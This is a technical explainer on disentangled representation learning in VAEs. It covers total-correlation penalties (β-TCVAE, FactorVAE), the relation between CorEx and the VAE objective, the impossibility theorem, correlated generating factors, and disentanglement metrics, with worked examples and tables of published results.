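Shuffling keeps the distribution of each dimension but removes the dependence between them. In the example with codes near (−1, −1) or (1, 1), shuffling produces all four combinations of −1 and 1 equally often, so (1, 1) has probability 1/2 among the real codes and 1/4 among the shuffled ones. Given equal numbers of each, an ideal discriminator would assign a code near (1, 1) a probability D = 2/3 of being real. The ratio D/(1 − D) is then 2, and its base-2 logarithm gives an estimate of 1 bit, which is the correct total correlation.

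A real discriminator is less accurate. On dSprites, Kim and Mnih found that it consistently underestimated total correlation. The true value still fell during training, and fell further when γ was larger, so the discriminator was useful for training the autoencoder. Training was stable with ten-dimensional codes and batches of 64 images.

FactorVAE's performance also depends on the design of the networks. Chen and colleagues found that it performed worse than β-VAE on dSprites when the autoencoder used fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, even though they trained FactorVAE for twice as many steps and tried penalty weights up to 80.

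Neither method's estimate of total correlation during training is reliable for comparing finished models. *Towards Better Understanding of Disentangled Representations via Mutual Information* (2019) recommends a slower calculation from large samples instead. *Estimating Total Correlation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2020) breaks total correlation into a sum of mutual information terms and estimates each one, but *Understanding the limitation of Total Correlation Estimation Based on Mutual Information Bounds* (2023) identifies sources of bias in that approach too.

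### Independent samples with dependent averages

Even if total correlation were estimated perfectly, the penalty would apply only to codes sampled at random from the encoder's distributions. After training, researchers normally represent an image by the mean of its distribution instead. These means can be strongly dependent even when the sampled codes are nearly independent.

In a two-dimensional example from Cheng and colleagues, the first dimension's mean varies across images with a variance of 1, and the second dimension's mean is always one-tenth of the first. Either mean determines the other exactly, so their total correlation is infinite. Adding noise with variance 0.01 to the first dimension and variance 1 to the second reduces the correlation between the two values to about 0.1 and their total correlation to about 0.007 bits. The noise hides the fact that the second mean duplicates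 the first, and it leaves the second dimension with almost no information.

For Gaussian means, limits on the noise can provably keep the total correlation of the sampled codes bounded while that of the means grows without limit. This helps explain why a stronger penalty lowered the total correlation of the sampled codes but raised that of the means in earlier experiments. One remedy is an additional penalty that keeps the encoder's noise small, which produced means with much lower total correlation.

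### How CorEx and the VAE are related

The VAE objective also turns out to be closely related to CorEx. Gao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2018), in *Auto-Encoding Total Correlation Explanation*, start from the combined objective that Ver Steeg presented in 2017. With Z as the factors, they write it as a quantity to maximize:

TC(X; Z) − TC(Z) = TC(X) − TC(X|Z) − TC(Z).

In the usual encoder, the dimensions of the code are independent once the input is known. The objective then equals

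[ I(X₁; Z) + … + I(Xₙ; Z) ] − [ I(Z₁; X) + … + I(Z_d; X) ].

The first sum rewards a code that is informative about each observed variable, and the second charges for the information stored in each dimension. Both are difficult to calculate exactly, so Gao and colleagues use bounds. For any decoder p(xᵢ|z), I(Xᵢ; Z) is at least H(Xᵢ) plus the average of log p(xᵢ|z). For any fixed distribution r(zⱼ), I(Zⱼ; X) is at most the average of D( q(zⱼ|x) ‖ r(zⱼ) ). Together these give

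CorEx objective ≥ H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) + the average of [ E[log p(x|z)] − D( q(z|x) ‖ r(z) ) ].

The entropies depend only on the data, so they don't affect training. The remaining terms are the VAE objective if r is the standard normal prior and the decoder models the observed variables as independent given the code. Many VAEs for images meet these conditions. Training one therefore raises a lower bound on the CorEx objective, but the bound may be loose and the resulting factors may not be the best for CorEx.

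The condition on the decoder matters because a more flexible decoder can generate each pixel from the pixels before it, reproducing the dependence among pixels without using the code. Such a model may fit the data well, but its factors explain no total correlation and would score zero on CorEx's measure of informativeness.

Gao and colleagues also derive FactorVAE's objective from this bound by giving TC(Z) a weight of β instead of 1, which yields the VAE objective minus (β − 1)TC(Z), apart from the constant. FactorVAE can thus be seen as an approximate form of CorEx that gives extra weight to independence among the factors.

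### AnchorVAE

The same analysis led Gao and colleagues to AnchorVAE, which concentrates information in a few chosen dimensions. It adds λ I(Zₐ; X) to the objective for each chosen dimension a. In practice, this reduces the weight on that dimension's KL penalty from 1 to 1 − λ, whereas β-VAE raises the weight for every dimension. In text anchoring, the user ties a topic to a particular word, but in AnchorVAE the user chooses only which dimensions should be informative, not what they should represent.

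Gao and colleagues trained AnchorVAE with 2,048 dimensions on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. They set the penalty weight to 0.5 for five dimensions, and these became the five most informative. Changing them one at a time altered skin color, head direction, smiling, the amount of hair and the lighting. In an ordinary VAE with the same network, the most informative dimension mixed skin color with hair, and the next mixed facial expression with head direction.

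These results suggest that letting a few dimensions carry more information can make them easier to recognize. However, the evidence is the researchers' own inspection of generated faces, and they named the properties after seeing the images.

### How finely should the penalty divide the code?

A total-correlation penalty treats each dimension as a separate factor. This suits properties that a single number can describe, such as size, but some concepts need several. A smooth code for rotation, for instance, might use the sine and cosine of the angle. These are strongly dependent because they are the coordinates of a point on a circle, so the penalty would discourage this code even though it represents one concept.

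In *Disentangling Granularity*, Chen, Xiang and Wang (2025) examine what happens when the penalty applies to groups of dimensions. With four dimensions in two pairs, total correlation splits into dependence within the pairs and dependence between them:

TC(z) = I(z₁; z₂) + I(z₃; z₄) + D( q(z) ‖ q(z₁, z₂) × q(z₃, z₄) ).

β-STCVAE divides the code's dimensions into groups and penalizes dependence between groups but not within them. Its "disentangling granularity" is the group size divided by the largest size allowed. A code with 12 dimensions can have groups of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 6, so its granularity ranges from 1/6 to 1. With one dimension per group, the model is β-TCVAE. *Break The Spell of Total Correlation in β-TCVAE* (2022) introduced β-STCVAE and compared it with HFVAE, a similar method that also penalizes dependence within groups.

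Chen, Xiang and Wang trained more than 100,000 models on five image data sets, varying the group size, the number of dimensions and the size of the network. For each network size, they found the granularity that gave the highest evidence lower bound. The best granularity fell and then rose as the networks grew. They suggest that small networks need several dimensions to capture one complete feature, medium-sized networks need only one, and large networks learn features complex enough to need several again.

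With a suitable group size, β-STCVAE achieved a higher bound than β-TCVAE in all cases except some on dSprites. This is partly expected, because penalizing less of the total correlation brings the training objective closer to the bound itself. This effect alone would not explain the V shape, since it would favor large groups for every network.

They also concluded from generated images that small groups tend to separate simple features and large groups more complex ones. β-STCVAE had higher average disentanglement scores, though they varied more between runs. The right group size depends on the data and the network, so users have another setting to choose. The method also allows a single concept to occupy several dimensions, and the penalty doesn't stop unrelated properties from mixing within a group.

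### Recent use in fluid simulation

Researchers now use these methods to compress scientific simulations. *Advances in Scientific Machine Learning for Coupled Fluid Flow and Transport* (2026) describes β-VAEs as well suited to complex systems such as turbulent flows. In *Agentic Exploration of PDE Spaces Using Latent Foundation Models for Parameterized Simulations* (2026), Vishwasrao, Giral and colleagues apply β-TCVAE to fluid flowing past two cylinders, one behind the other. They trained on half of the 28 cylinder spacings in their dataset of 89,614 velocity and pressure snapshots. The encoder reduces each snapshot from 98,304 numbers to two. The penalty weights total correlation by 15, the dimension-wise KL by 1 and mutual information by 0.

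A separate model generates sequences of codes for any chosen distance between the two cylinders, and the decoder turns them into flows. A system of language-model agents used this simulator to examine about 1,600 combinations of distance and measurement location. One result was that the wake's loss of momentum was greatest about 1.2 cylinder diameters in front of the rear cylinder's center, whatever the distance.

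Vishwasrao and colleagues call the two-number code disentangled, but they validate the system by comparing its flows, and quantities calculated from them, with full simulations. These comparisons show that the compressed model is useful, but not that either number has its own physical meaning. The agents did not need the numbers to have one, because they specified the distance between the cylinders directly.

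## Does independence single out the right factors?

β-TCVAE and FactorVAE push the total correlation of a code toward zero, in the hope that the independent dimensions they end up with are the factors that generated the data. This hope faces two difficulties. Any set of independent factors has infinitely many mixtures that are just as independent. And the properties people name are often correlated, in which case a code that separates them incurs a larger penalty than one that mixes them.

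### Rotating two independent factors

Suppose the objects in a set of images vary in size s and brightness b, which are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. Now define two new variables:

u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (b − s)/√2.

Replacing size s and brightness b with u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (b − s)/√2 rotates the axes by 45 degrees. Both new variables have a variance of 1, and their covariance is half of Var(b) − Var(s), which is zero. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so u and v have the same joint distribution as s and b, and both pairs have a total correlation of zero. The decoder loses no information, because it can recover size as (u − v)/√2 and brightness as (u + v)/√2. But raising u makes the object larger and brighter at once, and raising v makes it smaller and brighter. Rotating by any other angle would also keep the variables independent.

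Normal distributions are a special case. If s and b are instead uniform between −1 and 1, the possible pairs fill a square, which becomes a diamond in the rotated coordinates u and v. When u is near its maximum, v must be near zero, so each helps predict the other. Their total correlation is 0.44 bits. ICA relies on this dependence. If the data are linear mixtures of independent sources, and at most one source is normally distributed, then making the outputs independent recovers the sources up to order and scale.

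Neural networks aren't limited to linear mixtures, however, and a nonlinear function can bend the diamond back into a square.

### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is always possible. Let z = (z₁, …, z_d) have at least two dimensions and a probability density that factorizes, so that p(z) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d). Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f, from the set of possible codes to itself, such that

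- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, and
- changing any one dimension of z changes every dimension of f(z). In symbols, ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, except possibly on a set of probability zero.

The proof constructs f:

1. Replace the value of each dimension with its percentile. The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile with the value at that percentile of a standard normal distribution. The results are independent standard normals.
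3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix A that has no zero entries. Such a matrix rotates or reflects the space, which leaves independent standard normals independent and standard normal.
4. Reverse the second step and then the first. This restores the original distribution.

Only the third step mixes the dimensions, so by the chain rule ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ is Aᵢⱼ times nonzero numbers. Locatello and colleagues set A = I − 2wwᵀ, where w is a unit vector whose first entry is √α and whose other entries are all equal. Each α between 0 and 1/2 gives a different matrix with no zero entries, so there are infinitely many such functions.

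Suppose two factors are uniform between 0 and 1, and A is the 45-degree rotation. The pair (0.5, 0.9) becomes (0.82, 0.82). If only the first factor changes, from 0.5 to 0.9, the new code is (0.97, 0.50), so both of its dimensions change. Yet across the whole data set, the new codes fill the same square as evenly as the original factors.

A model that generates images from z and one that generates them from f(z) can produce exactly the same distribution of images. An unsupervised method is trained only on the images, so it cannot identify the true model, even with more data. If its code matches the factors of one model, it completely mixes those of the other.

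The theorem assumes independent factors with a density, which excludes categorical factors such as shape. Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent factors. The theorem also places no restriction on how the code produces the image. It therefore rules out a general guarantee, but a method can still succeed on particular data if its built-in preferences, called inductive biases, happen to suit that data.

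ICA researchers already knew a version of this problem. In 1999, Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that independence does not determine the sources when the mixing can be nonlinear. Independent components are easy to produce from almost any variables. For example, people's heights and foot lengths are related, but replacing each height with its percentile, and each foot length with its percentile among people of the same height, gives two independent variables, however the originals were related. Locatello and colleagues added an explicit construction in which every factor affects every dimension of the alternative code.

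### Why VAEs often find the axes anyway

In practice, VAEs do sometimes give size one dimension and position another. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, trace this to a computational shortcut in the usual encoder, which draws its noise separately for each dimension. They show that the evidence lower bound would otherwise stay the same when the encoder and decoder both rotate the code, provided the prior looks the same from every direction, as the standard normal does. But the usual encoder cannot produce the correlated noise that a rotated code may need, so some rotations score better than others.

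As a small linear example, suppose that one unit of size changes the image by 3 units, one unit of brightness changes it by 1, and the two changes are at right angles in the space of pixel values. The encoder adds noise with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. When the noise is small, it affects the VAE's penalty almost entirely through the product σ₁σ₂, so we fix that product at 0.01.

- If each factor has its own dimension, the noise adds 9σ₁² + σ₂² to the squared reconstruction error. The smallest possible value is 0.06, with σ₁ about 0.06 and σ₂ about 0.17.
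- If the code is at 45 degrees to the factors, each dimension changes the image by √5 units, and the noise adds 5σ₁² + 5σ₂². The smallest possible value is 0.10, with both at 0.1.

For the same penalty, the aligned code reconstructs better because it can encode size precisely and brightness loosely. Rolínek and colleagues extend this reasoning to nonlinear decoders and show that the noise tends to make the decoder locally orthogonal, meaning that small changes in different dimensions alter the image in perpendicular directions. This resembles principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data by the perpendicular directions in which they vary most.

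The preference disappears if both factors change the image equally. If each changes it by 3 units, the noise adds at least 0.18 at every angle. Burgess and colleagues' account of β-VAE had the same gap.

This mechanism does not involve total correlation. β-TCVAE and FactorVAE normally use the same kind of encoder, so some of their success may come from the encoder's noise rather than from the penalty that distinguishes them. The mechanism also selects directions by their effect on pixels, so these directions match the properties people name only if those properties change the image in perpendicular directions and by different amounts.

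### Decoders and side information

Restricting the decoder can also rule out rotations. An additive decoder, for example, turns each part of the code into its own image and adds the images together. This works well when each part describes one object. But if the parts are rotated mixtures of two objects' positions, moving one object requires changing both parts at once, and in general no sum of separate images can reproduce the scene. An additive decoder can separate objects, but it is poorly suited to properties of the whole scene, such as artistic style.

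Side information can also identify the right factors. Suppose the program receives pairs of images that differ in only a few factors. If only size differs, one dimension of the code (s, b) changes, but both dimensions of (u, v) change. A program that favors codes in which few dimensions change will therefore choose the right axes.

Timing can serve the same purpose. Suppose the images come from a video in which size has a correlation of 0.9 from one frame to the next and brightness only 0.1. In any single frame, u and v are independent, but the covariance between u in one frame and v in the next is (0.1 − 0.9)/2 = −0.4. Requiring independence across frames as well as within them therefore excludes the rotated code. It would not do so if both factors had the same correlation from one frame to the next.

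Recent work still depends on such additions. In *Deep Deterministic Nonlinear ICA via Total Correlation Minimization with Matrix-Based Entropy Functional*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a network to minimize the total correlation of its outputs directly, without a discriminator. They acknowledge that without structural constraints or auxiliary information, the sources it finds may be independent but not unique. In 90 simulations with three noisy sources, the recovered sources had an average spatial similarity of 0.89 to the true ones, compared with 0.84 for the best of eleven linear ICA methods. This is encouraging for signals of that kind, but the theorem implies that low total correlation cannot fully explain the result.

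### When the true factors are correlated

The rotated codes considered so far only tie with the right one. With correlated factors, they can beat it.

Suppose height and foot length follow a joint normal distribution, each with a variance of 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. Their total correlation is

−½ log₂(1 − 0.8²) = 0.74 bits.

The sum and difference of height and foot length have covariance Var(height) − Var(foot length), which is zero, so they are independent and their total correlation is zero. The penalty is therefore lower for this pair than for height and foot length. People might call the sum "overall size", but hardly anyone has a word for the difference. Height is also independent of how much longer or shorter a person's feet are than expected for their height.

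Relabeling or rescaling the two factors separately doesn't make them independent. If one dimension determines height and another determines foot length, the dimensions share at least as much information as height and foot length do, which is 0.74 bits. With β = 6, β-TCVAE would penalize such a code by at least 4.4 bits per image. A code can avoid this penalty only by mixing the factors or discarding information about them.

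The noise mechanism favors the same mixture. If height and foot length affect the image equally and at right angles, the principal directions of the data are their sum and difference.

*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general version for VAEs. The proof assumes that the prior's dimensions are independent, the true factors are not, and some smooth one-to-one function with a smooth inverse turns the distribution of the factors into the prior. Under these conditions, a model can match the true distribution of the data only if its code mixes the factors. A model with separate dimensions for height and foot length, for example, would draw them independently from the prior and so generate too many tall people with small feet.

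But people don't always want a code that fits the data perfectly. People can imagine a tall person with small feet, and a useful code should be able to represent one. Träuble and colleagues also raise a concern about fairness. If one of two correlated properties is legally protected, a code that mixes them can let the protected property influence decisions about the other.

### Training on correlated images

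Träuble and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by correlating one pair of generating factors in each of several image data sets. The two factors cluster around a line, and σ measures their spread around it as a fraction of their range, so a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. They trained six kinds of VAE, including β-TCVAE and FactorVAE, each with six settings and five random starts per setting, for 180 models per version of the data.

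Their entanglement score is higher when two factors are harder to separate in the code. The last column gives the median score for pairs of uncorrelated factors.

| Data set and correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| dSprites: rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
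| MPI3D (a robot arm): its two joints | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

Stronger correlation led to more mixing on all three data sets, but the effect was large only on 3D Shapes. The scores are averages over all six methods, so they don't show whether a penalty on total correlation makes the problem worse than an ordinary VAE penalty does.

Träuble and colleagues examined the model with the best disentanglement score among the 180 trained on 3D Shapes with σ = 0.2. It separated the other factors well, but two of its dimensions each mixed size with viewing angle. One ran along the correlation line and the other across it, like the sum and difference of height and foot length. An overall score can hide this kind of failure because it averages over all the factors.

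The model still had the information, however. It could reconstruct large objects at small viewing angles, a combination that had essentially zero probability in its training data. The codes for these new images extended the grid formed by the training codes, but the grid was at an angle to the axes.

A linear regression trained on size and angle labels for just 100 images realigned the two mixed dimensions, reducing the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17. Using 10,000 labels reduced it only to 0.15. The linear correction can fail for properties without a natural order, such as color, for which a nonlinear correction works better.

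Träuble and colleagues got even better results by training models on pairs of images that differed in a single factor, without labels for which one. The pairs preserved the correlation, so when size was the factor that differed, it usually differed only a little. The models still often achieved perfect disentanglement scores, however strong the correlation was.

### Allowing any combination of values

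Another approach keeps training unsupervised but replaces independence with a weaker condition. Cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow can stand on sand. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires only that every combination of factor values can occur, however rarely. The paper calls this a factorized support, since the support of a distribution is the set of values with nonzero probability.

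Their penalty works on two dimensions of the code at a time. The program combines every value of one dimension in a batch of images with every value of the other, and measures the distance from each combination to the nearest actual code. The penalty is the largest of these distances. For instance, if all the codes lie at (−1, −1) or (1, 1), the combination (−1, 1) is 2 units from the nearest code, so the penalty is 2. Moving one image to (−1, 1) and another to (1, −1) would reduce the penalty to zero, even if the two dimensions remained strongly correlated.

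Roth and colleagues trained more than 20,000 models on images with correlated generating factors and tested them on images with uncorrelated ones. Their main measure was DCI disentanglement, which is computed by training a program to predict the factors from the code. A score of 100 means that each dimension of the code helps predict only one factor. The correlations between pairs of factors had σ = 0.1, except in the last column, where one factor was correlated with all the others with σ = 0.2. The scores are medians over at least ten random starts.

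| Data set and method | No correlation | One pair | Two pairs | Three pairs | One factor with all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes: FactorVAE | 66.1 | 70.8 | 57.2 | 46.8 | 31.6 |
| 3D Shapes: β-TCVAE | 77.1 | 71.1 | 63.8 | 47.3 | 49.9 |
| 3D Shapes: β-TCVAE with support penalty | 85.7 | 75.2 | 68.3 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| dSprites: FactorVAE | 25.7 | 15.1 | 13.4 | – | 14.7 |
| dSprites: β-TCVAE | 30.9 | 24.0 | 11.4 | – | 20.9 |
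| dSprites: β-TCVAE with support penalty | 53.1 | 26.5 | 27.8 | – | 24.8 |

FactorVAE and β-TCVAE did much worse when several pairs of factors were correlated. Adding the support penalty improved β-TCVAE in every comparison, but with three correlated pairs in 3D Shapes, the score still fell from 85.7 to 51.6. On MPI3D, the best setting for the combined method gave zero weight to the total correlation penalty and the other VAE penalties. It scored 32.8 without correlations, compared with 26.6 for β-TCVAE alone.

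The impossibility theorem also applies to the requirement of a factorized support. The theorem's function f keeps the whole distribution of the code unchanged, including its support, so a completely mixed code can satisfy this requirement too. Roth and colleagues accept this and rely, as other methods do, on the biases of the encoder and decoder.

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (Jung, Lee and Hong, 2025) tests combinations more directly. The program encodes two images, builds a new code by taking each part from one image or the other, and decodes it. Training rewards the encoder when the resulting image is realistic according to a separate image generator and when encoding that image again reproduces the combined code. If the parts were rotated mixtures of size and color, swapping one could produce values outside the normal range.

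On 3D Shapes without correlations, this method scored 0.84 on DCI disentanglement (here on a scale from 0 to 1), while β-TCVAE and FactorVAE both scored 0.61. When Jung and colleagues introduced correlations with σ = 0.1, as Roth and colleagues had done, the method scored 0.80 with one correlated pair of factors, 0.81 with two and 0.80 with three.

These are the most stable results under correlation so far, but the test was small, with one data set, three random starts and no comparison with other methods. The model also represents each factor with a vector instead of one number and has a much stronger decoder than a VAE, so comparing its scores with Roth and colleagues' would not isolate the effect of the training objective. The explanation is also incomplete, because swapping parts at random produces combinations that are rare in correlated data, and an image generator trained on such data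 should score them as less realistic. That could in principle push the encoder toward mixed factors, although it evidently did little harm in this test.

The method also depends on a rule that people choose for how parts may combine. Properties such as color and size occur once per scene, so the program swaps each only with its counterpart. Objects are interchangeable, so the program can put any object in any place. When Jung and colleagues applied the rule for objects to the 3D Shapes dataset, the disentanglement score fell from 0.89 to 0.13. By choosing the rule, people supply much of the information about what counts as a factor.

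### When independence removes information

Enforcing independence can do harm even when people supply labels for the factors. Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, study correlations that the labels hide. Suppose a program has to recognize walking and running in motion data from several people. One person may usually stroll while another walks briskly, yet both are labeled "walking". If the program makes its code for activity independent of its code for identity among all the walkers, it may lose the difference between a stroll and a brisk walk, which it needs to tell a brisk walk from a run.

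Hu and Chen's method divides the examples under each label into clusters and requires independence only within each cluster. They prove that this still loses information if a cluster contains several subtypes that are correlated with the other property, so they keep revising the clusters during training.

In one test, models had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. In the training images, color was correlated with both the digit and its parity, and the test images reversed these correlations. Ordinary supervised training reached 79.2% accuracy. Several methods that make the codes independent, or make them similar across colors, reached only 54% to 59%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The factorized support method reached 66.5%, and Hu and Chen's method 85.2%. On photographs of working dogs and pets with indoor and outdoor backgrounds, Hu and Chen's method reached 68.3%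 and ordinary training 55.6%.

None of these programs was a β-TCVAE or FactorVAE, and all had labels, but their results are consistent with the information loss expected from the 0.74-bit example.

### Why CorEx can keep correlated factors

The 2014 version of CorEx does not penalize dependence among its factors, so it can represent two correlated concepts as separate factors. Suppose two fair coins agree 90% of the time, and three people correctly record each coin. The natural factors are the two coins, which have a total correlation of 0.53 bits. An alternative pair, the first coin and a variable for whether the coins agree, is independent. Both pairs determine all six records.

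| Pair of factors | Total correlation between them | Most correlation explained, by CorEx's measure |
|---|---|---|
| The two coins | 0.53 bits | 4 bits |
| The first coin, and whether the coins agree | 0 | 3.59 bits |

A penalty on total correlation favors the independent pair, but CorEx favors the two coins, because each coin is repeated in three records, while no single record gives any information about whether the coins agree. In the second row, the first coin has to account for all six records, and the other factor explains nothing. A second layer of CorEx can then explain the remaining 0.53 bits between the two coins.

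The objective that Ver Steeg presented in 2017, TC(X|Y) + TC(Y), leads to the opposite result. TC(X|Y) is zero for both pairs, so the choice depends on TC(Y), which is lower for the independent pair.

Even the 2014 version merges concepts that are too closely related. If the coins agreed more than about 94% of the time, one factor for all six records would explain more than separate factors for the two groups of three. The example is also an easy case because every record depends on only one coin. A pixel can depend on an object's position, size and color at once, so placing each pixel in a single group would not separate those properties.

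## Do the factors match the labelled properties of images?

Many different codes satisfy independence, so researchers need experiments to determine whether β-TCVAE and FactorVAE find the properties that people would name. Most of these experiments use computer-generated pictures whose generating factors are known. In pictures of simple shapes, both methods can find position and size but are less successful with shape and rotation, and two training runs of the same method can produce very different codes.

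### The test images

| Data set | Images | Generating factors (number of values) |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 737,280 | shape (3), size (6), rotation (40), horizontal position (32), vertical position (32) |
| 3D Shapes | 480,000 | shape (4), size (8), viewing angle (15), colors of floor, wall and object (10 each) |
| Cars3D | 17,568 | car (183), camera elevation (4), direction of view (24) |
| MPI3D, complex version | about 460,000 | object color, shape and size, camera height, background color, and two movements of a robot arm |

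dSprites, 3D Shapes and Cars3D each contain exactly one image for every possible combination of factor values, so the generating factors have a total correlation of zero. This favors methods that look for independent factors.

Most of the labels are properties anyone could name. Car identity in Cars3D is an awkward case, because the 183 cars that *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) lists for the dataset have no natural order along a single dimension. *L-VAE* (2025) describes the complex version of MPI3D, which shows four real objects on a robot arm.

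Chen and colleagues trained models on synthetic faces labelled with horizontal angle, vertical angle and lighting. The CelebA dataset contains 202,599 face photographs, but no record of the factors that generated them.

### Three scores

The mutual information gap measures whether one dimension of the code holds much more information about a factor than any other dimension does. Suppose the object in a set of images varies in position and size, and each factor has four equally likely values, so its entropy is 2 bits. Dimension A gives the exact position, dimension B gives the exact size, and dimension C gives only whether the object is in the left or right half of the image.

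- For position, A has 2 bits of information and C has 1 bit, so the gap is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5.
- For size, B has 2 bits and the other dimensions have none, so the gap is (2 − 0)/2 = 1.

The score is the average, 0.75. It falls short of 1 because C repeats part of what A already records.

The FactorVAE score, which Kim and Mnih introduced along with the method, tests whether holding a factor fixed also holds a dimension fixed:

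1. Choose a factor and give it the same value in a whole batch of images, while the other factors vary at random.
2. Encode the images and calculate the variance of each dimension, divided by that dimension's variance over the full data set.
3. Record which dimension varied least.
4. Repeat this many times, and assign each dimension to the factor that was most often fixed when that dimension varied least.
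5. On new batches, use these assignments to guess which factor is fixed. The score is the proportion of correct guesses.

The code with dimensions A, B and C scores 1, because A and C stay constant when position is fixed and B stays constant when size is fixed. Random guessing would score about 0.2 on dSprites, which has five factors. A model that always identified four of the factors and never the fifth would score 0.8.

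Kim and Mnih designed this score to replace one by Higgins and colleagues, in which a linear classifier predicts the fixed factor. That classifier can use elimination to identify a factor that the model hasn't encoded. In one case, a β-VAE got a perfect result on dSprites even though it encoded only position and size, not rotation.

DCI disentanglement, the score used in the tests on correlated images, is calculated from how each dimension's importance for prediction is divided among the factors. A dimension's score is 1 minus the entropy of that distribution, with the logarithm scaled so that the maximum entropy is 1. The overall score is the average of the dimensions' scores, weighted by their importance. With two factors, a dimension whose importance is 80% for predicting size and 20% for predicting position scores only 0.28.

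DCI disentanglement penalizes a dimension that mixes factors, while the mutual information gap penalizes a factor that is spread over several dimensions. The choice of score can reverse which of two models ranks higher. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) shows two models of 3D Shapes that look about equally disentangled when one dimension is varied at a time. The FactorVAE model had a mutual information gap of 0.66 and a DCI score of 0.77, while the DIP-VAE-I model, which directly penalizes correlations between the mean codes, had 0.33 and 0.94.

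### Position and size, but not shape or rotation

On dSprites, Kim and Mnih trained ten models for each penalty weight. The best average score on the FactorVAE metric was about 0.82 for FactorVAE and 0.73 for β-VAE, with nearly the same reconstruction error. Both methods could find horizontal position, vertical position and size. Both struggled with rotation and shape, though β-VAE struggled more, and neither captured shape robustly.

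The two difficult properties were also the last that the code captured when Burgess and colleagues gradually let more information reach the decoder. Shape poses a further problem because it has three unordered values, whereas a VAE's dimensions are continuous. Kim and Mnih tried a competing method, a version of InfoGAN, with one three-valued dimension reserved for shape. In its best run, the model learned only size, and training pushed the dimension meant for shape towards encoding position.

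On 3D Shapes, the best FactorVAE and the best β-VAE both scored a perfect 1.00. Other runs did worse, and across many random starts both methods had trouble separating shape from size. These scores show that both methods can find the labelled properties, but a user without labels would not know which run to keep.

Chen and colleagues found a smaller difference between the best models on dSprites, with a mutual information gap of 0.53 for β-TCVAE and 0.50 for β-VAE. Models that scored about 0.5 represented the factors in separate dimensions, while those that scored near 0.1 clearly mixed them. β-TCVAE had the highest median score of the methods they compared, but about half of its runs could still score poorly.

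These scores leave out shape, which Chen and colleagues treated as noise. They also understate how well the models handled rotation. An ellipse looks the same after half a turn, and a square after a quarter turn, so no method could recover the recorded angle from such an image. The learned dimension for rotation rose and fell twice per turn for ellipses and four times for squares, so it tracked what a viewer can see even though it didn't match the label.

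Chen and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence that the penalty helps. They trained 40 models for each penalty weight on dSprites and on the synthetic faces. For β-TCVAE, weights that gave a lower average total correlation also gave a higher average mutual information gap. The relationship was weaker for β-VAE.

### Names for the dimensions of faces

For photographs of celebrities, the evidence comes from the researchers inspecting generated faces themselves, as it did for AnchorVAE. Chen and colleagues listed 15 attributes that β-TCVAE learned from CelebA, among them smiling, gender, skin color, face width, glasses and side bangs.

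The 15 named attributes correspond to fewer than 15 dimensions, because some attributes appeared only when a dimension moved in one direction. Mustache and glasses share a dimension, as do smiling and shadow, so moving either dimension from one end to the other produces two unrelated changes. Chen and colleagues varied the dimensions by up to six standard deviations, far beyond the values that ordinary photographs produce. At that distance, β-TCVAE could still produce complete baldness or a narrow face, while β-VAE had difficulty doing so.

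Kim and Mnih found sensible-looking factors in CelebA too, but they warned against relying on such pictures to compare methods. To compare methods fairly, someone would have to inspect many faces, random starts and stages of training, and the judgments would still be subjective. Still, they called inspection the only option for data without known generating factors. The named dimensions show that recognizable properties can appear in a code, but not how often this happens or whether other people would choose the same names.

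### More than 12,000 models

The original experiments did not show how much of the success was due to the penalty. Locatello and colleagues tested this in the 2019 paper that also contains the impossibility theorem. They trained six kinds of VAE, including β-VAE, β-TCVAE and FactorVAE, using six penalty strengths for each kind and 50 random starts for each strength. They did this on seven data sets, for a total of more than 12,000 models. Every model used the same network design and a ten-dimensional code.

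No method was consistently best. The scores overlapped so much that a lucky run with a poor penalty strength often beat an unlucky run with a good one. To measure this, Locatello and colleagues tried to predict each model's score from how it was trained. The method alone explained 37% of the variation in scores on average, and the method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random start.

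All six methods try to make the aggregated posterior factorize, so the 37% mostly reflects differences between ways of pursuing that aim, not the effect of penalizing dependence. Locatello and colleagues also fixed the six penalty strengths in advance, and they acknowledge that some methods might have done better with other strengths.

The variation would matter less if users could recognize a good run without labels. Locatello and colleagues checked whether disentanglement scores correlated with quantities that need no labels, including the reconstruction error, the evidence lower bound and the total correlation of the sampled codes. They found some correlations but no consistent pattern. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' result, which concerned averages over 40 runs. Averaging evens out the effect of the random start, which still matters to a user who has to choose one model.

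Users also couldn't safely reuse a good setting found on labelled data. In the 2020 version of the study, Locatello and colleagues chose the setting that scored best for one random start, then compared it with a randomly chosen model from another start.

| What stays the same | How often the chosen setting does at least as well |
|---|---|
| Score and data set | 81.9% |
| Data set only | 62.1% |
| Score only | 59.6% |
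| Neither | 52.7% |

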